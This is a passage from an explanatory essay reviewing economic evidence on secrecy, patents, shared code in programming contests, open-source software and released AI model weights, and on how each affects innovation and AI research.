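This seems to conflict with the court cases, which showed no blocking in chemicals, but the chemical companies in those cases could negotiate a price with each other. During the war, an American firm could hardly negotiate with an enemy one, and the Germans were well ahead in many lines of chemistry. So knowing whether the two sides could make a deal is more informative than knowing that the field was chemicals. The studies also used different measures. Moser and Voena counted American inventions across a field, while Galasso and Schankerman counted citations to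 individual patents.

The war could have distorted the American result if it pushed researchers towards some chemicals and away from others. Baten, Bianchi and Moser studied inventors in Germany and concluded that wartime demands had left the licensed fields weaker to begin with. They found that German invention in those fields rose by 28% after the licensing, so losing the American patents does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. But a single wartime seizure is a poor guide to what companies would do if they expected to lose their rights regularly.

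### Inventions that the government kept secret

All of these episodes changed who could use an invention that was already public. Galasso and Schankerman warn that abolishing patents would push inventors towards work they could keep secret, which could hinder other researchers more than patents do. Researchers who can read a patent may find a way around it or think of something new, which they can't do when the invention is kept secret.

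The clearest evidence on secrecy comes from the Second World War. The United States Patent and Trademark Office ordered applicants to keep the inventions in more than 11,000 patent applications secret and withheld their patents. According to Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, the orders were most concentrated in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them together at the end of the war.

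*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), the latest version of the study, found that companies that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected kinds of technology and had not fully returned by 1960. In a summary for VoxEU, Gross adds that the shift was strongest among companies outside the wartime research effort. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, and companies could not sell the inventions while they were secret.

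The secrecy orders did what the government wanted, which was to keep inventions from the enemy. Gross tracked when other people started using new technical terms from the titles of the secret patents. The terms hardly appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war was over. The orders also kept the ideas from American engineers who could have built on them.

A secrecy order took away an inventor's patent, right to talk and chance to sell all at once, which seriously complicates these results. A company might have changed direction because it had no reward for its work, regardless of whether others would have learned from it. The government also picked the inventions it considered sensitive, and demand for radar and synthetic materials would have changed after 1945 anyway. The effect on other people's use of the ideas is more credible than any exact estimate of how much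 invention the country lost.

### The 18-month rule

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 shortened a milder form of secrecy. The US patent office had kept each application confidential until it granted the patent, which could take years. The act required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. On average, inventions became public about a year and a half earlier, and inventors could still get patents.

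*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with their European "twins", which the new law did not affect. After the change, the American patents were cited more often and sooner, and applicants became less likely to abandon their applications. New patents also overlapped more with distantly related patents and less with very similar ones. These results are consistent with inventors learning earlier what others had done, borrowing what was useful and dropping projects that someone else had already finished.

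Some of the faster citation is nearly automatic, since people can't cite a document they can't see. The changes in overlap and abandonment are harder to explain that way. The European office already published applications after 18 months, so a determined engineer could have found many of the twin inventions there. The effect on inventions patented only in America may therefore have been larger. In the working-paper version, Hegde and colleagues also compared companies by how long patents had been taking in their fields. Companies whose fields had waits one standard deviation longer raised their research spending by 4% after the law took effect, so earlier disclosure did not lead the most exposed companies to cut back.

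Publishing early can even help the inventor. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024) point out in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* that it establishes sooner who invented something first, which strengthens the claim to the invention, though this benefit depends on having a patent to claim.

### Secret laboratories and restrictive licences

A leading AI company that publishes neither weights nor methods most closely resembles the inventors under wartime secrecy orders in Gross's study, because outsiders can't build on a training method they have never seen. But the company still sells its model, so rivals know what is possible, whereas an engineer in 1943 often didn't know that a secret radar component existed. Rivals can also study the model's answers, and some train their own models on them, a practice called *distillation*. Employees can move between AI companies too, as Bell's scientists did. Secrecy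 in AI should therefore slow competitors less than the wartime orders did, though it has no end date and nobody will lift it for the whole industry at once.

The 18-month rule suggests that making laboratories publish sooner would help, particularly if they are repeating one another's failed experiments. But the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so an 18-month delay in AI would mostly reveal methods that competitors had already matched or replaced. The delay would have to be much shorter to affect the frontier, which would also take away more of the first company's lead.

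A restrictive licence on published weights is much more like a patent or Celera's terms, because everyone can look at the model but some people can't use it as they wish. It also tends to be a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the bargaining model, though a large company can ask the developer for a special deal. A start-up will probably choose another model instead. Researchers who only want to examine the weights may carry on much as they did with patented genes, unless the terms also stop them from sharing what they build.

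Removing those restrictions would then help small companies most, and mainly in markets the developer doesn't control. If the developer also owns the phone, app store or office software that an AI product needs to reach customers, it can give the weights away and still keep competitors out, as Bell did with its telephones.

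## Contests in which everyone could see the best solution

The studies of genes, mice and patents rarely measured whether the best work in a field improved any faster. This is easier to measure in online programming contests. An organiser posts a problem, people submit programs to solve it, and a computer scores every program on the same scale. The best score so far is the frontier, and the contest's log records exactly when it improved. The organiser also decides whether entrants can read one another's code immediately, after a few days or only at the end. Comparing contests with different rules shows how seeing other entrants' solutions affects the frontier.

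### Nineteen contests with a change of rule

MathWorks, the company behind the MATLAB programming language, ran week-long contests of this kind from 1998 to 2012. About 120 people took part in a typical one, mainly for reputation, since a winner might get a branded T-shirt. Nobody could write a program that solved the problems exactly in the time available, so there was always room for a better approximation. Once the computer had scored an entry, anyone could read its code, change it and submit it as their own. The first six contests worked this way from the start, but in the other thirteen everything stayed hidden for the first two days.

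Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, used the change as a natural experiment. They compared the hidden days of the later contests with the same stretch of the open contests, and with the open days of the later contests. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many record-setting entries as hidden phases over the same interval. This test uses only the 19 MathWorks contests and their 45,914 entries. The full paper covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine datasets, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any.

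That figure probably overstates the effect of visible code. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* that entrants saw no scores on the first hidden day, even their own, and on the second learned only how their own entries ranked. So they could see neither the leader's code nor how much their own changes had helped. Lemus and Marshall (2021) point out in *Dynamic Tournament Design* that a public ranking may discourage some contestants and spur on others, so feedback can raise or lower effort. The comparison within the later contests is also weakened because entrants received two days of other people's work at once on the third day, which could have set off a larger burst of records than steady openness would have.

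### Why visible code should produce more records

Yin and Wang explain the result with a small model. A solution has many parts, and its total score is a weighted sum of the parts' scores. A *radical* attempt ignores the current leader and draws a new random score for every part, while an *incremental* attempt keeps the leader's solution and redraws the score of a single part. Once someone improves that part, incremental attempts move to the next.

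A random draw beats the best of *k* earlier draws with a probability of 1 in *k* + 1, so the hundredth radical attempt has only a 1% chance of setting a record. Incremental attempts on one part get harder in the same way, but each success opens up a part that people have worked on less, where the odds are good again. If *p* is the share of attempts that are incremental, the average number of records after *n* attempts grows roughly as

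*S*(*n*) ~ *p* · *n*/ln *n* + (1 − *p*) · ln *n*

After 1,000 attempts, *n*/ln *n* is about 145 and ln *n* is about 7, so nearly all the records come from refining the leading solution. Publishing that solution's code raises *p*, because anyone can then refine it. If the code stays hidden, only its author can refine it, and everyone else must either improve their own weaker code or try to leap past a solution they can't see. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 (invented values) a little more than doubles the number of records after 1,000 attempts.

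But a contest can produce twice as many records without ending on a higher score. Yin and Wang assume that radical solutions differ from one another by more than all the accumulated refinements combined, so in their model openness mostly increases the number of small improvements.

The model also implies that hidden code gives the current record holder a growing advantage. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the holder's chance of setting the next record should halve, while everyone else's should fall a hundredfold. Yin and Wang found a similar gap in data-science contests with hidden solutions. Record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while other people's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Some of this gap must come from skill, because record holders are usually better than average and would probably have kept winning to some extent even if everyone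 had seen their code.

### An experiment with 733 programmers

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, avoided several of these problems by assigning the rules at random. They ran a contest with TopCoder, a programming contest company, using a problem from Harvard Medical School. Entrants had two weeks to write a program that would annotate 100,000 genomic sequences as quickly and accurately as possible. Boudreau and Lakhani split 733 volunteers into three groups of equal skill. One group could read every submission immediately, another could do so from the second week, and the third saw no one else's code until the end. All three could see the scores, so the experiment isolates the effect of visible code better than the MathWorks contests do.

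Each group competed for $2,000. In groups where code was visible throughout, half of the prize money went to people whose earlier submissions the winners said they had built on.

| | Visible throughout | Visible from week two | Hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Distinct approaches | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best final score | 100 | 83 | 71 |
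| Median final score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

Visible code discouraged people from entering. Only 14% of that group took part, compared with 19% of the group with hidden code. Those who did take part reported working fewer hours, 10.0 on average compared with 14.1, and tried fewer approaches. Their best program still scored far higher, although the median scores of these two groups hardly differed. Nearly all entrants in the visible group had read other people's submissions, about 34 each, and every program they submitted used an approach with above-average potential. Entrants in the hidden group spent much of their extra effort on approaches that could not have done well.

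The experiment's weakness is that it tried each rule only once, so one exceptional programmer could have decided a group's best score. It is reassuring, though, that the group with the mixed rule came out in between. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the higher quality. They are more confident that visible solutions make reuse easier but reduce effort and variety.

The drop in effort also matters for Yin and Wang's formula, which takes the number of attempts as given. Going from 319 attempts to 99 makes *n*/ln *n* about 2.6 times smaller, so openness would have to raise *p* by the same factor to keep the number of records unchanged.

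### What copying costs

Contestants who can read the leader's code are tempted to do little more than adjust it. In the MathWorks contests, Miu and colleagues found that half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the leader at the time. They sorted entries into *tweaks*, which modify the leader slightly, and *leaps*, which differ from it greatly. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by sixteen to one among entries that took the lead, so leaps usually failed to take it.

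A successful leap improved the score by about eleven times as much as a successful tweak. Leaps were only about 6% of the record-setting entries, but at that size they would account for roughly 40% of the total improvement. That share is approximate because the size of the gains varied enormously. Even so, a count of records gives a poor idea of where the progress came from.

The variety of code fell as each week went on. Copying did pool people's ideas, and a successful entry contained lines from about 19 different contestants. But Miu and colleagues worry that a promising new idea will get little attention if it doesn't take the lead at once, because improving the current leader is safer. In the published *Reviewers' comments* on their paper, a referee pointed to a similar problem in a breast-cancer prediction challenge, where compulsory code sharing may have encouraged a monoculture.

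Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, studied 1,964 people in the same contests. The people most likely to take the lead sometimes copied and sometimes went their own way. Those who always stayed close to the leading solution, or always ignored it, rarely took the lead.

One estimate of how much independent search is lost when solutions are shared comes from Kaggle, a website where organisations offer prizes for the best predictions from a dataset and teams can choose to share their code. Hou, Chen and Gu (2021), in *Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?*, followed 91 Kaggle contests week by week. More shared solutions led to a better top score the following week, and so did more teams, but adding teams helped less when more solutions had been shared. By their estimates,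 the gain from adding teams is almost nine-tenths smaller in a contest with 250 shared solutions, about the average, than in one with none, and it disappears at around 550. A large crowd is useful because its members try different things, and they do less of that when they all start from the same code.

Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, found less benefit from sharing. In their study of 25 Kaggle contests, sharing helped the individuals who did it but did not improve the contest's best or median result. With so few contests, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both Kaggle studies are also observational, and contests that attract a lot of sharing may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

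### Why an AI laboratory is not a contestant

Yin and Wang suggest that open AI development should advance the frontier faster than closed development, for the same reasons as in the contests. One difficulty is that the contestants could see the complete source code of the leading program, and the nearest equivalent in AI is an open-source model or a published training method, not a set of weights.

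Contestants could also test a change almost for free. A typical MathWorks contest received about 2,400 entries in a week, whereas few organisations can afford even one training run at the frontier. Yin and Wang's formula is meant for large numbers of attempts, but it gives a rough idea of how much the number of attempts matters. The term for refinement is about twenty times as large as the term for radical attempts after 1,000 attempts, but only about twice as large after 20. Visible solutions should therefore speed up AI research that people can do on small models much more than they speed up the training of the largest ones.

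A loss of variety could also be more serious when there are only a few laboratories at the frontier. A contest loses very little if one of a thousand Kaggle teams drops its own idea to copy the leader, whereas a fifth of the independent search is gone if one of five laboratories does so. But five laboratories may already be repeating many of one another's experiments in secret, as the hidden group in the TopCoder experiment probably did, and openness would save them that work.

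The contests had fixed prizes, so publishing a solution could not shrink the total reward, and half the prize money was set aside for people whose work the winners reused. Even so, about a quarter fewer people entered when code was visible. In a market, a company that publishes its best work may also lose sales, and it has no guaranteed share of what others earn by reusing that work. The effect on investment could therefore be larger than these contests can measure.

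MathWorks and TopCoder also made everyone disclose their code, whereas AI developers can choose whether to share, more like Kaggle contestants. Tausczik and Wang found that people who were doing well but not at the very top were the most likely to share. The top half a percent shared about half as often as those between the 80th and 90th percentiles, presumably because they had the most to lose. If AI companies behave the same way, outsiders will mostly refine models that are already behind the leader, and many of their improvements will narrow the gap without setting a new record.

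## Open-source software and the productivity of firms and AI developers

Much of the software that companies run is open source, so anyone may reuse its code. The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* reports that 96% of codebases contain open-source code. Economists can therefore compare thousands of companies over many years, whereas a programming contest shows only a few days of code reuse. They can't yet do this for open-weight models. AI developers also build their models with open-source tools, so part of this evidence is about AI itself.

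### How free code raises output

Open-source software most obviously saves companies money on licences. A start-up that runs Linux, a free operating system, on a hundred servers can spend the savings on something else, which matters most to small companies that find it hard to borrow. Free code also saves work. If fifty companies need a program that compresses images, one can write it and the other forty-nine can work on their own products. When any of the fifty fixes a mistake, the rest get the fix too. A programmer who learned the tool in an earlier job can use it on her first day in a new one, so companies spend less on training and have more people to choose from when hiring.

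Companies that keep their changes to open-source software private lose part of this benefit, because their staff must update their separate version, called a *private fork*, whenever the public one changes. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) describes a survey of 567 organisations by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. On average, the organisations maintained 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each for every new release, or more than 5,000 hours in total. The total is rough, because respondents estimated their own hours and the foundation would like companies to contribute more.

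Free software often comes with little official support, and someone has to know how to install it, adapt it and keep it running.

### A good with no price

Statistical offices value most goods by multiplying the price by the quantity sold. Open-source software usually has a price of zero, and because anyone may copy it, nobody knows the quantity either. Suppose 1,000 companies each replace a $1,000 server program with a free one that works just as well. They have as much software as before, but recorded spending on software falls by $1 million. Frank Nagle gives the example of Wikipedia in *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* (MIT Sloan Management Review). It replaced encyclopedias that people used to buy, so it has probably lowered measured GDP, although readers now have more information.

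The same error affects studies of productivity. If a company's output rises because of free software that is missing from its accounts, an economist will credit the gain to something the accounts do include, such as paid computers, or to good management. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, in *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, tracked organisations' use of free server software over a long period and found that updates to it distort analyses of where productivity comes from.

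### Companies that gained and companies that did not

Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, got round the missing price by measuring how much free software companies used instead of what they spent on it. He had data on the technology in use at more than 1,500 American companies from 2000 to 2009, and he concentrated on free operating systems such as Linux. He then estimated a production function, a formula that relates a company's output to what it puts in. In simplified form it is

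ln *Y* = *a* + α ln *K* + β ln *L* + δ ln *F*

Here *Y* is value added (what the company produces minus what it buys in), *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *F* is the amount of free software and *a* is everything else that makes the company productive. The number δ is the percentage by which value added rises when the amount of free software rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same.

Nagle's estimates of δ range from 0.002 to 0.008 for companies with the right complementary capabilities, so doubling the amount of free software would raise their output by 0.14% to 0.56%. For a company with $2.4 billion in value added, about the average in an earlier draft of the study, *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity* (Nagle 2016), the gain would be $3 million to $13 million a year. The effect is small, but the estimates cover only operating systems.

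Companies that produced information technology or used a lot of it already had programmers and equipment, and they became more productive in the year they adopted open-source software. Other companies gained nothing that year and only a little later. Small companies gained more than large ones. A company with nobody who can run and adapt an AI model will probably gain just as little from open weights.

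It is quite possible that well-run companies adopt free software sooner. Good management would then raise *a* at the companies where *F* is high, and δ would include part of the effect of good management. Nagle's draft addresses this in several ways. He reweighted the companies to make users and non-users of free software more alike. He also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any advantage that never changes. For some companies he had scores from the World Management Survey, which rates how well managers run their firms, and these scores did not correlate with the use of free software. Both versions of the study also use instrumental variables, the technique that Galasso and Schankerman applied to randomly chosen judges.

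These checks still leave gaps. If a company hires a gifted head of engineering who brings in Linux and improves everything else in the same year, comparing the company with its own past can't separate the effect of Linux from that of the other improvements. Nagle's estimates also changed a great deal between versions. The draft, which compared companies with one another, put δ at 0.093, more than eleven times the top of the published range. The published figures are more credible, but the size of the change is a reason to be cautious about any single estimate of this kind.

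Nagle also matched some of these companies with records of who had written code for Linux. Companies whose employees contributed got up to 100% more value from open-source software than those that only used it. The benefit came mainly from writing code, which experts then commented on, and much less from approving other people's code. Companies that can spare staff to work on Linux presumably already had better engineers, though, so what employees learned from contributing may explain only part of the difference.

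Some companies go further and develop their own products in the open. In *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development*, Singh, Ramasubbu and colleagues (2026) followed 977 American high-tech companies from 2001 to 2025. They found that open development raised gross margins by 4% to 5% on average, but only where outside volunteers did a substantial share of the work, around 35%. They advise managers to treat it as a way to bring in knowledge as well as cheap labour.

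### What it would cost to write the code again

Counting copies of free software shows what it adds at the companies that use it. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to value the software itself in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), which the Linux Foundation sponsored. *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (Whitacre, 2024) describes their method.

They first estimated that writing the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. They used COCOMO II, a standard model that estimates cost from the number of lines of code and the difficulty of the task. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies that used it, as if every company had to write its own copy. To count the users, they combined a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data from BuiltWith, a service that identifies the software behind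 websites. The total was $8.8 trillion. Wladawsky-Berger gives the range of their estimates as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The smaller figure is a *replacement cost*, the labour that went into the code. The larger one approximates its *usage value*, the labour that the code saves everyone who has it. Each dollar's worth of code therefore replaces about $2,100 of programming that users would otherwise do separately. A similar gap exists for any AI model that one company trains and thousands of others download.

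But companies would never spend $8.8 trillion rewriting the same programs. Whitacre, who had earlier estimated the value of open source, objects that if it disappeared, someone would write each package and sell it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou work through that case in an appendix and get $177 million, about 50,000 times less. Whitacre concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra without open source.

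But $177 million is too low. It is only about 4% of the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the packages once, and sellers would want to recover that cost. A company with the only good version of a widely used package could also charge a great deal for it. But no customer would pay more than the cost of writing its own version, so $8.8 trillion makes sense as a ceiling. The actual value must lie somewhere in the wide range between $177 million and $8.8 trillion. Even the $4.15 billion is uncertain, since counting lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical work, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out.

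### Start-ups and national output

If free code saves work, new companies should benefit most, because they can build a first product largely from parts others have written. Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) tested this in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* by comparing how much each country's residents took part in GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. When participation rose in a country, people there founded more technology companies the following year. The new companies were also of higher quality and more likely to aim at a global market.

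In an earlier version with the same title, Nagle and Greenstein (2020) estimated that 1% more code contributions led to 0.1% to 0.5% more technology start-ups and 0.6% more financing deals.

Countries with many good programmers will naturally write more open-source code and start more software companies, whether or not one causes the other. Wright and colleagues therefore looked for outside influences on participation. According to AcaWiki's *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, a summary of the study, these included the amount of code written in a country's three largest trading partners and whether the government had a policy on open source. Programmers abroad may draw local ones into shared projects without founding any local companies. However, a software boom in a large trading partner could also bring customers to local start-ups, which would inflate the estimated effect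 of open source, so this method is much weaker than one that relies on randomly assigned judges.

Open source added to countries' existing advantages but did not make up for missing ones, so a country needed skilled people to benefit. Nagle found the same pattern in companies.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021) predicts that 10% more contributions to open-source code would add 0.4% to 0.6% to the European Union's GDP each year and create more than 600 start-ups. That is 0.04% to 0.06% of output for each 1% increase in contributions, compared with 0.002% to 0.008% for each 1% increase in use among Nagle's companies. Some of this difference could be real, because code that one company contributes also helps others. But national output also grows with education and investment, which bring in more programmers too, and a forecast of this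 kind probably hasn't separated these effects completely.

### TensorFlow and share prices

In November 2015 Google open-sourced TensorFlow, its in-house software for building and training neural networks. Training such networks had been a rare, specialised skill, and the free tool made it much easier to learn. Because the release surprised most people outside Google, *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) treated it as a natural experiment.

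Daniel Rock used more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to work out which publicly listed companies already employed people with AI skills. He took those skills as a sign that the company also had what AI specialists need to be useful, such as data and suitable projects. He then compared how the market value of companies with more and fewer AI skills changed after the release.

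For companies with the right assets, 1% more exposure to AI skills was associated with about $11 million in extra market value. Rock's estimate was $3.3 million for companies in the third and fourth fifths of the ranking by AI skills, so the estimate depends a good deal on the comparison. He also compared companies that had deep-learning staff with a weighted mix of other companies whose value had previously moved similarly. By that method, the release raised the value of the companies with deep-learning staff by about $14 billion.

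Yet Rock found no matching rise in productivity. Changes in a company's AI skills between 2014 and 2017 did not explain changes in how much revenue it produced from its inputs. His explanation is that investors expected AI specialists to become cheaper.

Suppose a company has a project that would earn $10 million a year before wages but needs ten specialists who cost $1.2 million each. The company shelves it because it would lose $2 million a year. If investors expect the cost of a specialist to fall to $600,000, the project would make $4 million a year, and the share price rises before the company hires anyone. If the company also has a project already running with ten specialists that earns $15 million a year before wages, its profit would rise from $3 million to $9 million with no change in output. The extra $6 million would come out of the specialists' pay.

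A higher share price therefore shows that investors expected more profit, some from new work and some from lower wages. It doesn't show how much they expected from each, and their expectations can be wrong.

Companies with AI staff may also have been growing faster anyway. Rock controlled for fixed differences between companies and for many other skills, and he found that related skills did not show the same jump in value after the release. This makes a general technology boom an unlikely explanation. News about AI in particular is harder to rule out. In March 2016, four months after the release, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and news like this may have led investors to value companies with AI staff more highly.

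### PyTorch: free to use, but who decides?

Meta released PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, in 2017, and researchers came to prefer it. Almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code use it. The licence allows anyone to use and modify the code, so outsiders had full *access*, but they had little *control* because Meta decided the project's direction and only its employees could approve changes.

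In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with a board drawn from several companies. Access stayed the same and the same people kept making the daily technical decisions, but Meta could no longer set the long-term direction alone. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) uses this change to study the effect of control separately from the effect of access.

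Control matters most to companies that have to invest in the project before they can profit from it. A chip manufacturer must write special code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that code has little use elsewhere. If Meta later dropped support for the chips, the manufacturer would lose its investment, a risk economists call *hold-up*. A company that uses PyTorch to build an app faces less risk because it can keep using the code whatever Meta decides.

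Yue and Nagle collected every contribution that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023 and identified their employers from email addresses and online profiles. The table below shows the chance that a contributor submitted code in a given month, as implied by their estimates. It leaves out the six months before the announcement, when some companies already knew about the plan.

| Contributor's employer | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 |
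|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.4% |

The contribution rate for chip manufacturers doubled. Yue and Nagle report rises of 47% for chip manufacturers and 26% for all outside companies, mainly because they divide by the level after the change instead of the level before it. The estimate for all outside companies together is not statistically significant in the later period, and neither is the small fall among the companies that don't make chips. Google counts as a chip manufacturer because nearly all its contributions were to make PyTorch work on its own AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon took seats on the board but contributed no more than before.

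Nvidia was the only chip manufacturer to contribute less. It had little to gain from the change because it had long been the most regular outside contributor, and its chips were so popular that PyTorch could hardly have stopped supporting them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the handover, which could have made all chip manufacturers more interested in AI software. Yue and Nagle tested this explanation by looking at contributions to TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. If ChatGPT were the cause, chip manufacturers' contributions there should also have risen relative to other companies', but they did not. The test is good but imperfect, because PyTorch was already gaining users from TensorFlow and chip manufacturers had reason to follow them. Yue and Nagle found very few people who moved from one project to the other, but a company can move its budget without moving the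 same people.

Meta's own rate rose to 15.8% in the six months before the announcement and then fell back sharply. Because Meta employees had written more than 70% of all changes, the project as a whole gained very little. Nagle (2024) called Meta's decrease "significant" in an earlier abstract of the paper, while the 2025 draft calls it "small". The size of the decrease depends on which earlier months serve as the baseline. Meta also chose when to give up control, so it may have contributed less because of the transfer, or it may have made the transfer because it already planned to contribute less.

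### Better tools and the speed of the frontier

None of these economists measured how fast the best AI models improved. They counted output, market value, start-ups and contributions of code.

Shared tools could still affect the frontier more directly than published weights do, because the leading laboratories need them too. OpenAI and students both use PyTorch, for example. The PyTorch Foundation now also hosts DeepSpeed for more efficient training, Ray for spreading AI work across many machines, and vLLM for running trained models. An improvement to any of these tools is available to closed and open developers at the same time, so it could speed up the frontier without changing the lag between closed and open models.

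How much a laboratory gains from open-source tools depends on what it would have done without them. Google wrote TensorFlow for its own use before giving it away, and any laboratory that can afford to train a leading model could write something similar. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff would need 50 to build and maintain its own tools. Open-source tools would then free at most 5% of those staff for other work, and research would speed up by less than 5% if the laboratory is also short of computing power. A university group of six could not write such tools, so it gains far more.

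Cheaper computing power might be worth more to the leading laboratories than the staff time. If the chip manufacturers' extra work on PyTorch made it practical to train large models on chips other than Nvidia's, laboratories could buy more computing power for the same money. Yue and Nagle counted how often the manufacturers submitted code but did not test how well their chips ran afterwards, so the effect on training costs remains unmeasured.

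## Released weights and the work of AI researchers

Free tools such as PyTorch help people train models. Released weights let them skip most of that work and start from a model that someone else paid to train. A few economists and computer scientists have measured what researchers do with these models, and one of them has traced ideas from public research into some of the strongest open-weight models.

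### What the weights make possible

Researchers who have the weights can fine-tune a model, for example to read medical notes in a language the model handles badly. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, which needs less. This method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each matrix, or grid, of weights. Suppose *W* is a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model replaces *W* with *W* + *AB*, where *A* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *B* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 65,536, so the researcher trains only 0.4% as many numbers as *W* contains.

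Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer has to accept the company's training method and loses the fine-tuned version if the company retires the model. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) sorted 1.4 million references to AI models in scientific papers by whether the scientists only mentioned a model, used it unchanged, or customised it. Scientists who adopted an open model customised it 40% of the time, compared with 18% for closed models. Openness did not cause all of that gap, because scientists who already plan to customise a model will look for an open one.

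The weights also let researchers look inside the model. As it processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A researcher can record the activations, change some of them and check whether the answer changes. This helps to show which part of the model produces a given behaviour. A paid service usually returns only text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater instead. To find out whether a model has learned something about the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability it gives to "leaves" with the probability it gives to "water". If a closed model answers "clothes", the researcher can't tell how it ranks the other two.

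With released weights, researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores on a test of identifying prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Commercial chatbots also add hidden instructions and filters around the model, so outsiders can't tell which part caused a change. Downloaded weights stay the same, although different chips and software versions can still alter the model's answers slightly.

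Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research on how language models work. They accept using closed models to show that something is possible, to produce answers people can verify, such as mathematical proofs, and to study how commercial products affect the public. They also point out that weights alone are not enough to answer questions about training data. If the test questions were in the training data, a model may score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

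### LLaMA and activity on GitHub

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 gave researchers an unusual chance to measure how much additional research released weights produce. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares the public GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 other users. Using difference-in-differences, it estimates that LLaMA's release raised research activity by 40% to 140%.

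That is a wide range, and another of Habibi's estimates may lie well outside it. It comes from a Poisson regression, a method suited to counts, which estimates an effect *b* such that the release multiplies expected activity by e^*b*. Some researchers report *b* and others e^*b*, and Habibi reports 1.133 without saying which it is. Activity rose by 13% if the figure is e^*b*, but by about 210% if it is *b*.

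Habibi also gives the effect as 0.78 extra contributions a week. A 13% rise would mean that these researchers normally made about six contributions a week, and a 210% rise about one every three weeks. Six a week is much more plausible for people who write code for a living, so 13% is probably the right reading. That is less than a third of the low end of the 40% to 140% range.

Even a 13% rise may not all be due to LLaMA. The language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the other users before the release. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months earlier, setting off a boom in language-model research that largely didn't affect the comparison group. As a hypothetical example, if the gap between the groups was already growing by 0.1 contributions a week, and a study compared the eight weeks before a release with the two weeks after it, the average gap would be 0.5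 contributions larger after the release even if the release had no effect. A fairer comparison would be between language-model researchers whose work requires weights and those whose work does not.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Habibi sensibly ended the study before GPT-4 appeared to keep the two models' effects separate, but this leaves less than three weeks of data after LLaMA's announcement, too little to tell a lasting rise from a brief burst of interest.

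It is also unclear when the people in the study got access to the weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved researchers case by case until the weights leaked on 3 March. The first week in Habibi's data ends on 2 March, so it covers only restricted access, and the researchers' activity dipped that week. They may have been waiting for approval or reading Meta's paper, or the dip may be chance. If the later rise is real, the leak may have caused much of it, in which case restricted access had little effect on most of them.

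Habibi found no clear rise in industry researchers' public commits (saved changes to code). These researchers may have used LLaMA in private projects that GitHub does not show, or their employers may already have had similar models. The study gives no sign that LLaMA sped up the people most likely to work on frontier models.

Commits are also a poor measure of discoveries, because correcting a typing error and publishing a better training method both produce commits. Some of the activity around LLaMA came from people having to get it running. After the leak, according to CyberScoop, someone used Meta's GitHub page to propose adding a link to the leaked files, and GitHub counts such a proposal as a contribution. Habibi's study is therefore reasonable evidence that released weights prompt some extra public work, mostly outside companies, but weak evidence about how much of that work was useful.

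### Which models scientists choose

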